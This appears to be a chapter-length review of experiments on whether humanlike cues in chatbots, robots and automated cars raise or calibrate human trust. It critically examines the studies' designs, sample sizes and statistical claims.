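The effect differed between countries, which the overall result does not show. In Brazil, people reported more trust in the more humanlike chatbot and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, people reported less trust in the version with humanlike design features but without the sociable manner. Designers who tested only in Brazil or only in Japan might therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether humanlike cues raise trust.

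But these national differences are preliminary. The researchers compared several versions of the chatbot on several outcomes in six countries, and described the analysis as exploratory. With so many comparisons, chance will make a few differences look significant. If researchers predicted the Brazilian and Japanese results in advance and a repeat experiment confirmed them, that would be much stronger evidence that culture reverses the effect.

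This experiment does not measure calibration either. The researchers did not vary the chatbot's reliability, and a conversation about favourite meals gives it few chances to make a serious mistake. The game also measures whether people expect the AI to be generous, not whether they believe its answers. A person might expect David to keep the money and still accept his investment advice.

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) assigned 1,256 people to one of eight versions of a financial chatbot. The versions covered every combination of three cues: a photograph of a person or an image of a computer, the name David or a bot number, and a friendly or procedural style of conversation. Participants asked the chatbot how to invest their savings, received a recommendation and filled in a questionnaire.

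The style of conversation raised perceived human likeness the most, by 0.29 on a seven-point scale. The photograph added 0.20, a borderline result, and the name added almost nothing (0.007). But none of the cues, alone or in combination, significantly affected either cognitive trust, which concerns the adviser's competence and reliability, or affective trust, which concerns its warmth and goodwill.

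### Why perceived human likeness goes with trust

The paper's abstract nevertheless states that anthropomorphism reduces people's perception of risk "by increasing both cognitive and affective trust". For this claim, Reani and colleagues compared people who gave the chatbot different ratings for human likeness, rather than people who saw different versions of it. Those who rated it as more human also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust.

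These correlations are much larger than any effect of the cues, but they are weaker evidence about cause. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either David's photograph or a computer, so the two groups were otherwise similar on average. They could not randomly assign who would find the chatbot human, and people who did may have differed from the others in many ways, including how inclined they already were to trust it.

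Causation could run from trust to perceived human likeness, if people who like and trust a chatbot are more willing to credit it with human qualities. Something else could also raise both. For example, people who are more inclined to see human traits in objects may also be more trusting. Some people may also tend to give high ratings on any questionnaire, whatever it measures.

Good performance is another possible common cause. In their first study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked people what made the chatbot seem human or not. The most common answers concerned the flow of the conversation (32% of participants) and how well the chatbot understood the user's perspective (24%). Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or a soul. A chatbot that follows what the user means is likely to seem more human and to give more useful answers. People who trust it more may be responding to its usefulness,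 and would do so whether its picture showed a man or a computer.

Reani and colleagues defend their approach on the grounds that the same interface seems human to one person and mechanical to another, so the perception captures how strongly the cues affected each participant. They argue that the cues act on trust indirectly, through perceived human likeness. An indirect effect of this kind is possible, and the absence of a significant effect on trust doesn't rule it out. But it would have to be small, as a rough calculation from their figures shows:

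expected rise in trust = rise in perceived human likeness × trust associated with each extra point

The fully humanlike adviser scored 0.57 points higher for human likeness than the fully machinelike one. Across participants, each extra point of perceived human likeness was associated with about 0.41 more points of affective trust. Even if the whole association were causal, the humanlike adviser would have raised affective trust by only about 0.24 points (0.57 × 0.41) on a seven-point scale. With around 157 people using each version, a comparison would fail to detect a difference this small more often than not. The experiment is therefore compatible with either no effect or a slight one, and the strong correlation is no reason to expect a large effect.

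Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to trust it more, even though making it more humanlike did not raise trust overall. They describe this association as correlational because people's perceptions were an outcome of the experiment.

Suppose a company surveys its users and finds that those who describe its assistant as humanlike trust it twice as much as the others do. The survey doesn't establish that a new avatar would make the other users trust it more, or that the current avatar has misled anyone.

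### How far the worry about overtrust holds up

In the experiments, humanlike cues did not always make people trust a machine much more. A name alone barely changed how humanlike the machine seemed, emojis left trust unchanged, and the largest experiment found no overall rise in trust. In robots, such cues do raise trust on average, but only slightly. Companies still have a reason to add them, since about 80% of participants in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first study said they would prefer a more humanlike AI than the one they had just used.

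These null results are weaker evidence about the danger of accepting wrong answers, because the two largest experiments measured trust in a chatbot that participants never saw fail. In the studies where the machine did make mistakes, people's reliance on Pixie barely responded to its accuracy, and people agreed more with the warm chatbot's errors. Measuring average trust would not have revealed these signs of harm. Both findings need larger replications, particularly Bailey's, but they concern the outcome that matters most for calibration.

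The "machinelike" chatbots in these experiments were often quite humanlike. Yazan and colleagues' participants rated even the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warm one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the same language model for every version, which they note has strong social abilities by default. Such experiments estimate the effect of adding warmth to a chatbot that already converses fluently. They can't show how much people trust a system because it converses at all, which would require a comparison with something like a search engine or a form.

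Users would still have to spot a chatbot's errors even if the chatbot were plain. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. People who thought a question was harder were much less likely to agree with the answer, and perceived difficulty predicted agreement more strongly than warmth did. But each standard deviation of perceived difficulty reduced the log-odds of agreement almost as much for right answers (1.55) as for wrong ones (1.87). Participants were willing to doubt the chatbot but had only a poor idea of when they should.

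## Humanlike signals that change with the machine's certainty

A humanlike display could help people decide when to doubt a machine if the display changed when an error was likely. For example, a voice could rise as if asking a question, a simulated heart could beat faster, or a face could look confused.

### A voice that rises when the machine is wrong

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, compared humanlike voices that carried information about errors with humanlike voices that did not. They asked 98 undergraduates to identify ships through a simulated submarine periscope, with advice from a system called SAM. For each ship, SAM named the class (warship or merchant) and one of eight headings. Participants could accept the advice, or reject it and enter both answers themselves, and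 they received feedback after every ship. The analysis covers 93 of the participants.

SAM's advice was right for 48 of the 96 ships. It was always right in clear weather, always wrong in fog and right half the time in haze. It was also right for 67% of near ships and 33% of distant ones. These percentages are only possible if its accuracy followed this pattern:

| | Clear | Haze | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
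| Near ships | Always right | Always right | Always wrong |
| Distant ships | Always right | Always wrong | Always wrong |

In principle, participants could have predicted every error from what they saw on the screen. They didn't know the exact pattern, but the researchers had told them that SAM performed worse in haze and worse still in fog, especially at long range.

Some participants saw SAM as a camera lens, inspired by the computer HAL 9000 in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The rest saw a humanlike robot face. Everyone heard recordings of the same man, in one of three versions:

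- The monotone voice had no inflection.
- The meaningful voice fell, as in a statement, on the parts of the advice that were right. If SAM had the class or the heading wrong, the voice rose on that part, as in a question.
- The random voice had the same rises and falls, but every message contained one rise, which fell on the class or the heading at random.

The random voice therefore sounded human but gave no clue to SAM's errors.

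| | Monotone | Random | Meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated human likeness | 0.93 | 1.65 | 2.02 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.06 | 2.16 | 4.54 |
| Confidence in accepted advice (out of 7) | 4.99 | 4.97 | 5.79 |
| Trust questionnaire | 4.55 | 4.90 | 5.39 |

Participants who heard the random voice were no better at telling right advice from wrong than those who heard the monotone. With the meaningful voice, d′ more than doubled, from 2.06 to 4.54. People with no general leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice would accept about 85% of right advice and 15% of wrong advice at a d′ of 2.06, and about 99% and 1% at 4.54.

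The results for trust are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests when it reports "decisive evidence" that the meaningful voice beat both others on the trust measures. On the questionnaire, the data favoured a difference between the meaningful and random voices by a factor of only 1.2, which is hardly evidence. The random voice scored 0.35 points higher than the monotone, but that comparison was also inconclusive. Human-sounding inflection may have raised trust a little even when it carried no information, but the experiment was too small to tell, with about 31 people per voice.

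SAM's appearance made no detectable difference. Trust averaged 4.93 with both the face and the lens, and d′ was 3.06 with the face and 2.87 with the lens. But this was a weak test of human appearance because participants did not rate the face as more humanlike than the lens. In a follow-up survey, 17 people who saw both pictures rated the face as much more humanlike, so people may need a comparison to notice the difference. SAM's human voice may also have mattered more to participants than its picture.

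The researchers also trained only the people with the meaningful voice, telling them that SAM expressed certainty and uncertainty and having them practise until they could tell the two inflections apart. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a humanlike signal once they have learned it, but it does not test the main argument for such signals, which is that people can read them without training.

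### Trust as the ability to predict errors

Carter and colleagues ran the experiment to test their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM). The model describes a cycle in which people use their understanding of a machine to predict how it will perform in the current conditions, then see how it performs. If the result matches their prediction, they become more confident in their next one, and if it doesn't, they lose confidence and revise their understanding.

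HATEM defines trust as a person's confidence that they can predict the machine's errors. Reliability matters in this model because people use it to judge how often to expect a failure. But if they don't know *when* a reliable machine is likely to fail, a single unexpected failure can greatly reduce their trust.

The model predicts that a humanlike feature improves calibration only if it gives people information about the situation that helps them predict failures. It also predicts that any other medium that conveyed the chance of an error would work. If a human form has an advantage, it may be that people take in the information more easily.

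This definition of trust differs from Lee and See's. Someone who knows exactly when SAM fails will rely on it in clear weather and ignore it in fog. Lee and See would describe this person's trust as having high resolution. Under HATEM's definition, the person would count as trusting SAM, even though SAM is wrong half the time. Carter and colleagues' questionnaire covers both how well the system performs and how well the person understands it. Some of the higher score for the meaningful voice may therefore reflect a better understanding of what SAM is doing rather than a higher opinion of its performance.

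One pattern in the results fits HATEM well. Among people who heard the meaningful voice, those who were better at telling right advice from wrong also reported more trust (r = 0.57). The correlation was zero among people who heard the random voice.

HATEM also predicts that a merely humanlike appearance may raise trust at first, but that the effect soon fades as people see the machine fail. The experiment could not detect a temporary rise in questionnaire trust, because participants filled in the questionnaire only after all 96 ships. They also received feedback on every answer, whereas people who ask a chatbot for medical or legal advice may not learn for months, if ever, whether it was right, so unwarranted initial trust could last much longer.

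### A heartbeat that quickens in fog

SAM's voice had only two settings, certain and uncertain. In *Automation Transparency*, a simulator study from the late 2010s, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested a signal with more levels, a stylised heartbeat on the instrument panel of an automated car. They chose a heartbeat over a face because people find it hard to recognise small differences between facial expressions. Heart rate can take many values, and it rises when people make stressful decisions based on uncertain information.

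The human analogy is weaker for heart rate than for a voice or a face. As Kunze and colleagues acknowledge, a person's heart rate is not obvious to others, so drivers have little practice reading one. A racing heart can also mean excitement or exertion. The drivers who used the display received an introduction to it first.

The experiment involved 34 drivers, some with the display and some without. After 30 to 40 minutes of practice, they sat through a 20-minute motorway journey in which the car drove itself at 70 mph. Meanwhile they worked on a visual search task on a tablet. Fog, which interferes with a car's laser sensors, varied the visibility between about 91 and 1,006 metres. The displayed heart rate followed the visibility in a straight line:

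heart rate = 140 − 90 × (visibility in metres − 91) ÷ 915

The four fog levels therefore produced rates of 50, 80, 110 and 140 beats per minute. A number beside the animation gave the rate, and the screen turned red for half a second whenever the rate increased.

During the journey, an experimenter repeatedly asked drivers how much, as a percentage, they trusted the car to drive safely. Trust fell as the fog thickened among drivers with the display, but stayed about the same at every level of visibility among those without it. The display gave resolution to drivers' trust, but even in clear weather, drivers with the display did not trust the car significantly more than the others did.

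The automation failed once, near the end of the journey, in the thickest fog. It issued a takeover request seven seconds before the car would have hit a stopped vehicle, while another vehicle was passing on the right. The car was travelling at 70 mph, so the stopped vehicle was about 220 metres ahead, more than twice as far as drivers could see.

| | No display | Heartbeat display |
|---|---|---|
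| Shortest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Time until the driver first steered or used a pedal | 2.36 s | 2.09 s |

Drivers with the display stayed further from a collision and swerved less. The difference in reaction time could be due to chance, so the main benefit was probably better preparation. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the failure, drivers with the display increased their share of time looking at the road by about 22 percentage points and cut back on the search task. The other drivers hardly changed where they looked. Drivers with the display also answered more questions correctly when the researchers froze the simulation and asked what was happening around the car.

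The drivers without the display could see the fog too, but their trust did not change with it. The display linked the fog to the automation's uncertainty. A sentence in the briefing or a plain gauge might have done some of this. The experiment can't separate the effect of the heartbeat from that of the number beside it or the red flash, because the control group saw none of them.

The trust ratings are also open to bias, because a driver who has just seen a number on the panel go up may report less trust if that seems to be the expected answer. This less easily explains the shift in drivers' attention and the safer takeovers.

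### The cost of watching a display

The heartbeat took up a lot of drivers' attention. Before the takeover request, they spent 12% of their time looking at it. They reported more effort than the control group and particularly disliked having to keep checking for changes. They also completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather, when the car needed the least supervision. But the racing heart did not seem to make them anxious, since their own heart rates were similar to the control group's.

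Robot operators faced a similar trade-off in *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013). They guided a remote robot along a course while its reliability changed, and they could switch between levels of autonomy. Some also saw an indicator of the robot's confidence. According to a summary by Yanco, one of the researchers, in *Designing Robots for Humans*, the indicator made no difference to trust, but operators who saw it chose better when to take control. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload.

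This display changed how much operators relied on the robot but not how they rated their trust in it. In *Robot confidence and trust alignment*, Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues (2013) describe the ideal as trust that follows the robot's performance in real time. But Desai and colleagues found that trust has inertia, which may be why the ratings stayed the same.

But the comparison is rough, because the 16 people who saw the indicator averaged 22 years old and the 12 who did not averaged 37. Younger people may have switched modes more often anyway. The wider project's summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, states that status feedback "can improve trust", but that result may come from another of the project's studies.

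The 16 people who saw the indicator were split into two groups of eight, one with "semantic" feedback and one with "non-semantic" feedback. This design could separate the effect of a signal's form from the effect of its content. But Yanco reports the effects of feedback only in general, and groups of eight are too small to reveal anything except a very large difference.

Yanco concludes that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing. Another solution is to use a less busy sense. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020) summarises a later study in which Kunze and colleagues combined a display in the driver's peripheral vision with a vibration for the highest level of uncertainty. This combination reduced drivers' workload and improved their takeovers compared with a display they had to look at directly.

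*Feeling Uncertain* tested a belt of vibrating motors on 14 drivers. A vibration at one point on the waist showed the direction of an approaching vehicle. If the car's sensors couldn't tell which lane the vehicle was in, the vibration swept back and forth across the possible directions. Participants understood this signal and used it when they needed it, although it doesn't resemble anything a person does. SAM's rising voice also leaves the eyes free, and it adds no separate display to check because it is part of advice that people are already listening to.

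### When a sign of doubt raises trust

The confused face in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (2013) also avoids constant monitoring, by appearing only in unclear situations. It is an emoji-like figure with open palms. The researchers compared drivers who saw this symbol with drivers who received no information about uncertainty. Each driver used both more and less reliable automation. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had more time left before a collision, and they also knew more about the automation's fallibility.

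These drivers trusted the automation more, even though the face showed them a weakness. The two are compatible because a warning also changes what people should expect when there is no warning.

Suppose an automated car travels 100 stretches of road and fails on five. The face appears on ten stretches, including four of the five where the car fails.

| | Stretches | Failures | Stretches the car handles |
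|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Face absent | 90 | 1 | 98.9% |
| Face present | 10 | 4 | 60% |

Without the display, a well-calibrated driver would trust the car to handle 95% of stretches. With it, the driver should trust the car almost completely when the face is absent and much less when it is present. Averaged over the journey, the driver's trust should still be 95%. But if a researcher asks for a general rating, the driver may think of the usual state, when the face is absent, and give a higher answer than before. Rated trust can therefore rise when calibration improves.

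The rise in trust could also be unwarranted. A driver may just find the face likeable, or assume that a car that shows its uncertainty must be well made. The safety results favour the view that the rise was warranted, because drivers who merely trusted the car more would have had no reason to be better prepared for its failures, but they don't establish that all of it was.

In the invented example, one failure occurs while the face is absent and the driver has good reason to look away. An experiment can measure this danger only if it includes errors that the signal misses. SAM's meaningful voice marked every error, and the automation in the heartbeat experiment failed only at 140 beats per minute, so neither study included such errors.

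Carter and colleagues' result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because real machines cannot detect their own errors so perfectly. Suppose SAM's voice rose for 80% of its wrong advice and 20% of its right advice. A person who simply followed the voice would have a d′ of 1.68, which is worse than the 2.06 that participants achieved with the monotone, when they had to judge from the picture and the weather. People who combined the voice with their own judgement could do better than either figure, but people who stopped looking at the ship would do worse with the signal than without it.

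### Hesitation before advice

A person who is unsure often pauses before answering. *Expressing a robot's confidence with motion-based artificial subtle expressions* (2013) describes a robot that imitates this habit. Before giving advice with low confidence, the robot turns slowly towards the person, as if hesitating. "Artificial subtle expressions" are small signals that convey a machine's state alongside its main message. They can be movements or sounds, such as a tone that falls in pitch.

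The warning comes before the advice, so the person can listen more critically. But the movement may be easy to misread. A slow turn could mean doubt, a weak motor or a delay while the robot works out what to recommend. The 2013 abstract mentions "promising results" but gives no figures, so it is little evidence that people read the hesitation correctly or reject more bad advice because of it.

### The same warning in different forms

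None of the experiments with SAM, the heartbeat or the confused face included a plain display that showed the same information, so the benefits may have come from the information alone.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) came closer to a fair comparison. Participants flew a simulated drone to check a road for potholes. At each checkpoint they could use the drone's automatic inspection or look at a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather but only 50% in a storm. People who looked for themselves were right more than 80% of the time in either case, so participants should have stopped using the automatic inspection in the storm.

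The system warned participants if they chose the automatic inspection in the storm and had also done so at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. The warning depended on participants' behaviour as well as the drone's reliability. It took one of four forms: a red triangle, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." A fifth group received no warning. In this experiment, d′ measures how well the person and the drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them.

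| Warning | Participants | Manual inspections in the storm | d′ in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 22% | 0.38 |
| Red triangle | 18 | 37% | 0.52 |
| Falling tone | 22 | 42% | 0.61 |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 37% | 0.54 |
| Written sentence | 29 | 63% | 0.92 |

The written sentence worked best. It led to significantly more manual inspections than the cartoon eyes or no warning, and to a significantly higher d′ than no warning. By the last checkpoint the researchers analysed, 7% of the sentence group were still triggering the warning, compared with 63% of the eyes group.

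The sentence also contained more information than the eyes or the triangle, so this result does not show that words are better than eyes in general. Okamura and Yamada point out that it was the only warning that referred to the person's choice. The eyes and the triangle only suggested that something was wrong, and people had to work out what to do about it.

The red triangle is a better comparison for the eyes, since both are simple pictures that appeared beside the same button for two seconds. People responded to them almost identically, with 37% manual inspections in each group. This result doesn't support the idea that a human form makes a warning more effective. But with so few people, the standard errors are compatible with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also excluded 78 of the original 194 participants, who strayed off the route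 and ran out of time, and the people who remained may not have been equally skilled in every group.

All five groups also had a plain on-screen indicator that continuously showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. When reliability dropped in the storm, the people who received no other warning did not significantly change their behaviour. Adding a warning just after a risky choice helped more, and the red flash of Kunze and colleagues' display may have helped for a similar reason. A well-timed humanlike signal could therefore outperform a plain gauge even if its human form contributed nothing.

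The comparison of eyes and icons by Ebisu and colleagues doesn't settle the question either, because none of Cozmo's messages concerned its certainty.

### Plain displays of certainty

A display of uncertainty doesn't seem to need a human form to be useful. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested a row of seven bars, similar to the signal bars on a phone, on a simulated car's instrument panel. More bars filled as the automation's certainty increased. According to Kunze and colleagues' summary, drivers with the bars could look away from the road and do other things for longer than drivers without them, yet they took over faster when necessary.

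These benefits resemble those of the confused face and the heartbeat, but the results can't be used to rank the displays. Each experiment compared its own display with no display, and the traffic, failures and other tasks varied between experiments. Helldin and colleagues' drivers could attend less to the road, while Kunze and colleagues' drivers attended more to it in fog. That difference could come from the displays or from almost anything else about the two simulators.

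A plain report can also both raise trust and calibrate it, as the confused face may have done. In *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) found that a robot's report on its own proficiency raised people's trust and helped them judge when to rely on it.

Plain numbers, like a smile, can fail to show when a machine is likely to be right. Wolff (2022), in *How Confidence Information Influences Trust and Reliance in Human-Robot Teams*, asked 66 people to guide a robot through a simulated disaster site and decide what medical help each victim needed. The robot's recommendations were right 70% of the time. On the second of two missions, the robot also stated its confidence in each recommendation. These figures averaged 70%, matching its overall accuracy, but they varied at random from one victim to the next, so they could not help participants decide which recommendations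 to reject.

People trusted the robot more on the mission with the confidence figures, but Wolff found no clear relationship between the figures and reliance. The figures always came on the second mission, so practice might explain the rise in trust, although Wolff told participants that the second robot was a different model. Wolff also describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw a robot's confidence, but nothing about its reasoning, felt that they understood how it made decisions.

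## Eyes, faces and icons: what people understand and what they trust

A display can calibrate trust only if people read it correctly. People learned what SAM's rising voice and the heartbeat display meant before they used them, so those experiments do not show how people interpret a humanlike signal that nobody has explained. Researchers have tested unexplained signals mostly with messages simpler than doubt, such as where a robot is heading, what it is attending to or what it has just bumped into.

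### Passers-by and Cozmo's screen

Ebisu and colleagues set up their maze in a university atrium and recruited 37 passersby. The task imitated a rescue mission. Cozmo had the locations of the walls and participants could see the fires, so neither could plan a safe route alone. Participants steered Cozmo with a keyboard. After each move, Cozmo's screen showed a suggested next move, and if a participant gave no command for four seconds, Cozmo moved by itself along its planned path. Cozmo started with 100 health points, lost 10 for hitting a wall and 20 for hitting a fire, and had to reach the exit within 25 moves.

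One group saw animated displays and the other saw static ones. Both groups saw eyes and icons. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire and wrote down what they thought each signal meant. Three graders scored these interpretations as wrong (0), ambiguous (1) or right (2).

| Display | Mazes completed | Interpretation score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Static eyes | 70.6% | 0.84 |
| Animated eyes | 68.4% | 0.89 |
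| Static icons | 56.3% | 1.40 |
| Animated icons | 50.0% | 1.32 |

People understood the icons much better than the eyes, and the differences between the displays were significant. The average answer about the eyes was worse than ambiguous. One sentence in the paper gives static eyes as the best understood display, but this is probably a slip, because static eyes had the lowest score of the four and the abstract and conclusion both give static icons as the best understood.

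Yet people completed more of the mazes with eyes than with icons, about 69% against 53% when the static and animated versions are pooled. Chance could easily explain this gap. Ebisu and colleagues report no significance test for completion, and the percentages suggest only about 20 attempts with each display (70.6%, for example, is 12 out of 17). With so few attempts, a gap this large would arise at least one time in seven even if the two kinds of display were equally good. The evidence that static eyes did better than animated eyes is weaker still, since one more failure with static eyes would have put them behind.

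If the advantage of eyes is real, it may come from the messages for left, right and forward, which matter most for finding the exit of a maze. The interpretation score averages all eight messages, so eyes could convey these three well and still score badly overall if people misread the signals for a wall or a fire. Separate scores for each message would test this explanation, but the paper gives only the averages.

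People who saw animated displays rated their trust at 7.9 on an 11-point scale, compared with 6.1 for those who saw static displays. They were also more satisfied (8.3 compared with 6.9). Both differences were significant. The comparison combined eyes and icons, so it does not show whether people trusted one more than the other.

Animation raised trust without any sign of making the robot more useful. Averaged over eyes and icons, interpretation scores were nearly identical for animated (1.10) and static (1.12) displays. The group that saw animated displays completed slightly fewer mazes, both with eyes and with icons.

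It is still unclear whether a trust score of 7.9 was too high or 6.1 too low. Calculating d′ for eyes and for icons would require the rates at which participants followed Cozmo's safe suggestions and its dangerous ones, but Ebisu and colleagues report neither rate. Their experiment measured how well people understood the displays and how much they trusted the robot, but not whether they trusted its good suggestions more than its bad ones.

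### Feeling sure and being right

Participants in the Cozmo experiment also rated how well they understood the displays. These ratings did not correlate significantly with the interpretation scores for any of the four displays, though all four correlations were positive, ranging from 0.16 for animated icons to 0.49 for static eyes. Judging from the p-values, only about 14 people saw the static displays, and in a group that small a correlation must exceed roughly 0.53 to be significant. There may be a moderate link between felt and actual understanding that the experiment was too small to detect. Even so, a designer who only asked people whether they understood the robot would learn little about whether they did.

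*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) found a similar gap with a larger sample. The paper concerns robots that stand still while planning a movement. Even robotics researchers sometimes think such a robot is idle, and some have nearly been hit when its arm suddenly moved. Human characters in films rarely cause this confusion, because animators show a character's "thought" before the action, for instance by moving the eyes or head before the body.

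Dooley, an animator at Pixar, applied this technique to a computer model of the PR2, a robot with arms and wheels. In the animations, the robot opened a door, delivered a drink, ushered someone into a room or asked a person to plug it in. Some viewers saw only the movements that each task required. Others also saw the robot show forethought by looking where it was about to turn, or by examining the door handle and scratching its head. The 273 viewers watched clips of the robot before it acted, wrote down what they thought it was trying to do, and rated how sure they were.

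Viewers were more confident in their interpretations when the robot showed forethought (5.69 versus 5.20 out of 7), but not detectably more accurate (p = .37). Forethought also made the robot seem more appealing and approachable. Accuracy depended far more on the task: 84% of descriptions were correct for the door task, but only 29% for the ushering task.

The measure of accuracy was crude, because a description counted as correct only if it contained one of two keywords. For the ushering scene, these were "direct" and "greet", so a viewer who wrote that the robot was inviting a guest inside would have scored zero. Takayama and colleagues also suspect that the scenes gave viewers strong hints. Viewers could probably guess that a clip with a robot and a door was about opening the door, whether or not the robot scratched its head. Forethought might help more in a busier setting. *Animation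 Techniques in Human-Robot Interaction User Studies* (2018), a review of 27 articles, concluded that animation does help people understand what a robot intends to do.

Still, greater confidence without greater accuracy can be dangerous. Someone who is wrongly sure which way a robot will turn may step into its path, when they might have waited for it to pass if they were unsure.

Viewers' opinions of the robot's ability were also easy to change. In a second set of clips, the robot succeeded or failed, and some viewers then saw it react with happiness or disappointment. Success raised ratings of its competence and intelligence by 0.88 points out of seven, and showing a reaction raised them by 0.86, although reacting does not improve a robot's ability to open doors.

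### Gaze that shows what a robot has registered

Eyes and posture can be much more useful when they reveal something people could not otherwise see. Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* with Leonardo, an expressive humanoid robot that did not speak. Participants taught Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and talking, checked that it had learned them, and told it to turn all the buttons on. Leonardo worked autonomously and sometimes missed a pointing gesture or misheard a phrase.

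In both versions of the experiment, Leonardo nodded or shook its head in answer to yes-or-no questions and looked at a button before pressing it. In one version it also gave signals without being asked. It looked at whatever the participant pointed to, then back at the participant, and it shrugged with a questioning expression if it could not understand an instruction. In the other version it stared straight ahead instead, so the participant might not discover a teaching error until they asked it to do something with the button.

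The researchers analysed videos of 18 sessions, nine of each version. With the extra signals, participants finished in 101 seconds on average, compared with 175 seconds without them, and the sessions averaged three errors instead of six. The difference in time was larger when more went wrong:

| Errors in the session | Average time with extra signals | Average time without |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 64 s | 82 s |
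| 2 to 4 | 119 s | 184 s |
| 5 or more | 118 s | 401 s |

The last row exaggerates the benefit, because the worst session with the extra signals had six errors and the worst without them had 11. Breazeal and colleagues also report no significance tests for these times. Nine people per group is very few, particularly when the robot's sensors had more trouble with some people's accents or sleeves than with others'.

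The videos make the result more convincing because they show how the signals helped. Participants used Leonardo's gaze to check whether a message had got through. They kept pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, and lowered their hand when it looked back at them. If they wanted to name the blue button but saw that Leonardo was still looking at the red one, they quickly pointed to the red one and named that instead. Participants without this signal often peered into Leonardo's eyes anyway to see whether it was responding.

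On the questionnaire, people who saw the extra signals said they understood the robot better, but these results were borderline, reaching significance only on a one-sided test, which counts differences only in the predicted direction. The signals did not change how effective people thought the interaction had been. In Takayama and colleagues' experiment, the humanlike movements improved people's impressions but not their measured accuracy. With Leonardo, the improvement was clearer in what people did than in what they reported.

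Because people read these signals readily, a false one can mislead them. In one session, Leonardo accidentally nodded after a participant named a button. The participant took the nod as confirmation and took longer than usual to discover that the robot had not learned the name. An unfamiliar light might have been less misleading, since the participant would have had less reason to assume it meant yes.

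The experiment does not establish that the signals had to be humanlike, since a small lamp beside each button could also have shown which one Leonardo had registered. It also does not separate the effects of the gaze and shrugs from those of the blinking and idle movements that Breazeal and colleagues added to make the robot seem alive.

### Eyes compared with arrows

An arrow is the obvious plain alternative to eyes for showing direction. *The potential of robot eyes as predictive cues in HRI* (Onnasch, Schweidler and Schmidt, 2023) compared a pair of arrows, human eyes and two designs of robot eyes in an on-screen study with 39 people. Participants found all four easy to read, and all four directed their attention.

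A real robot is a harder test, because its movements compete with the signal for attention. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025) used Sawyer, an industrial robot with one arm and a screen. The arm moved towards one of six coloured squares while participants tried to predict which one. The screen showed 14 participants abstract eyes looking at the target, another 14 arrows pointing at it, and the remaining 14 neither.

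People shown the eyes looked at the correct square earlier than people shown no cue. But neither the eyes nor the arrows significantly improved the speed or accuracy of people's predictions. In the final block of trials, people took 3.9 seconds to choose the right square with either cue and 4.2 seconds without one, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers had not told participants what the cues meant. Eleven of the 14 people shown the eyes and nine of the 14 shown the arrows said they had used the cue only sometimes or never.

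Oddly, trust ratings fell after the first block, in which every cue was right, and rose after the second, in which two cues pointed to the wrong square. Only nine of the 28 people given cues noticed the mistakes. Most people were not using the cues, so their trust was unlikely to depend on how reliable the cues were. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch suggest that the ratings reflected people's growing familiarity with the arm's movements.

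Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch then changed the procedure and ran it twice, again with 42 people each time (*Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, 2026). This time, participants learned in advance that the eyes or arrows showed where the arm would go, and they watched a demonstration. The eyes and arrows also pointed straight at the target and stayed there, whereas in the earlier experiment they had first followed the arm.

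This time the eyes helped people look at the target sooner and predict it faster, as long as the cues were reliable. After two wrong cues in the middle of the session, people shown eyes and people shown arrows both became slower. Their trust also fell, then recovered as the cues became reliable again. According to Pupil Labs' *Can Robots Communicate Intention with a Simple Glance?*, a summary by the maker of the eye-tracking glasses, people responded to the wrong cues by looking less at the screen and more at the arm, which was sensible because the arm was now the better guide.

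Both trust and attention therefore changed with the signal's reliability, but the ratings can't show whether people adjusted by the right amount. Thirty-six of the 38 cues were right, so a well-calibrated person who noticed both errors would have become only slightly more cautious.

The change between the experiments weakens the claim that people can use a robot's gaze without training. In 2025, the eyes attracted attention without an explanation, but most people did not deliberately use them. The explanation, the demonstration and the clearer design were introduced together, so we cannot tell which caused the improvement.

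Pupil Labs reports that the eyes helped more, and more consistently, than the arrows. Each experiment had 14 people per cue, so the size of this advantage is uncertain. Other research is mixed. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch cite an experiment by Gregory and Jackson in which gaze and arrows directed attention about equally well, and arrows sometimes did better.

Any advantage of the eyes probably did not come from making Sawyer seem human. In the 2025 experiment, people rated its appearance as barely humanlike whether it had eyes (12 out of 100), arrows (9) or neither (9). Eyes can direct attention without convincing people that the robot has a mind, which favours simple eyes when a designer wants people to know where a robot is going but not to overestimate it.

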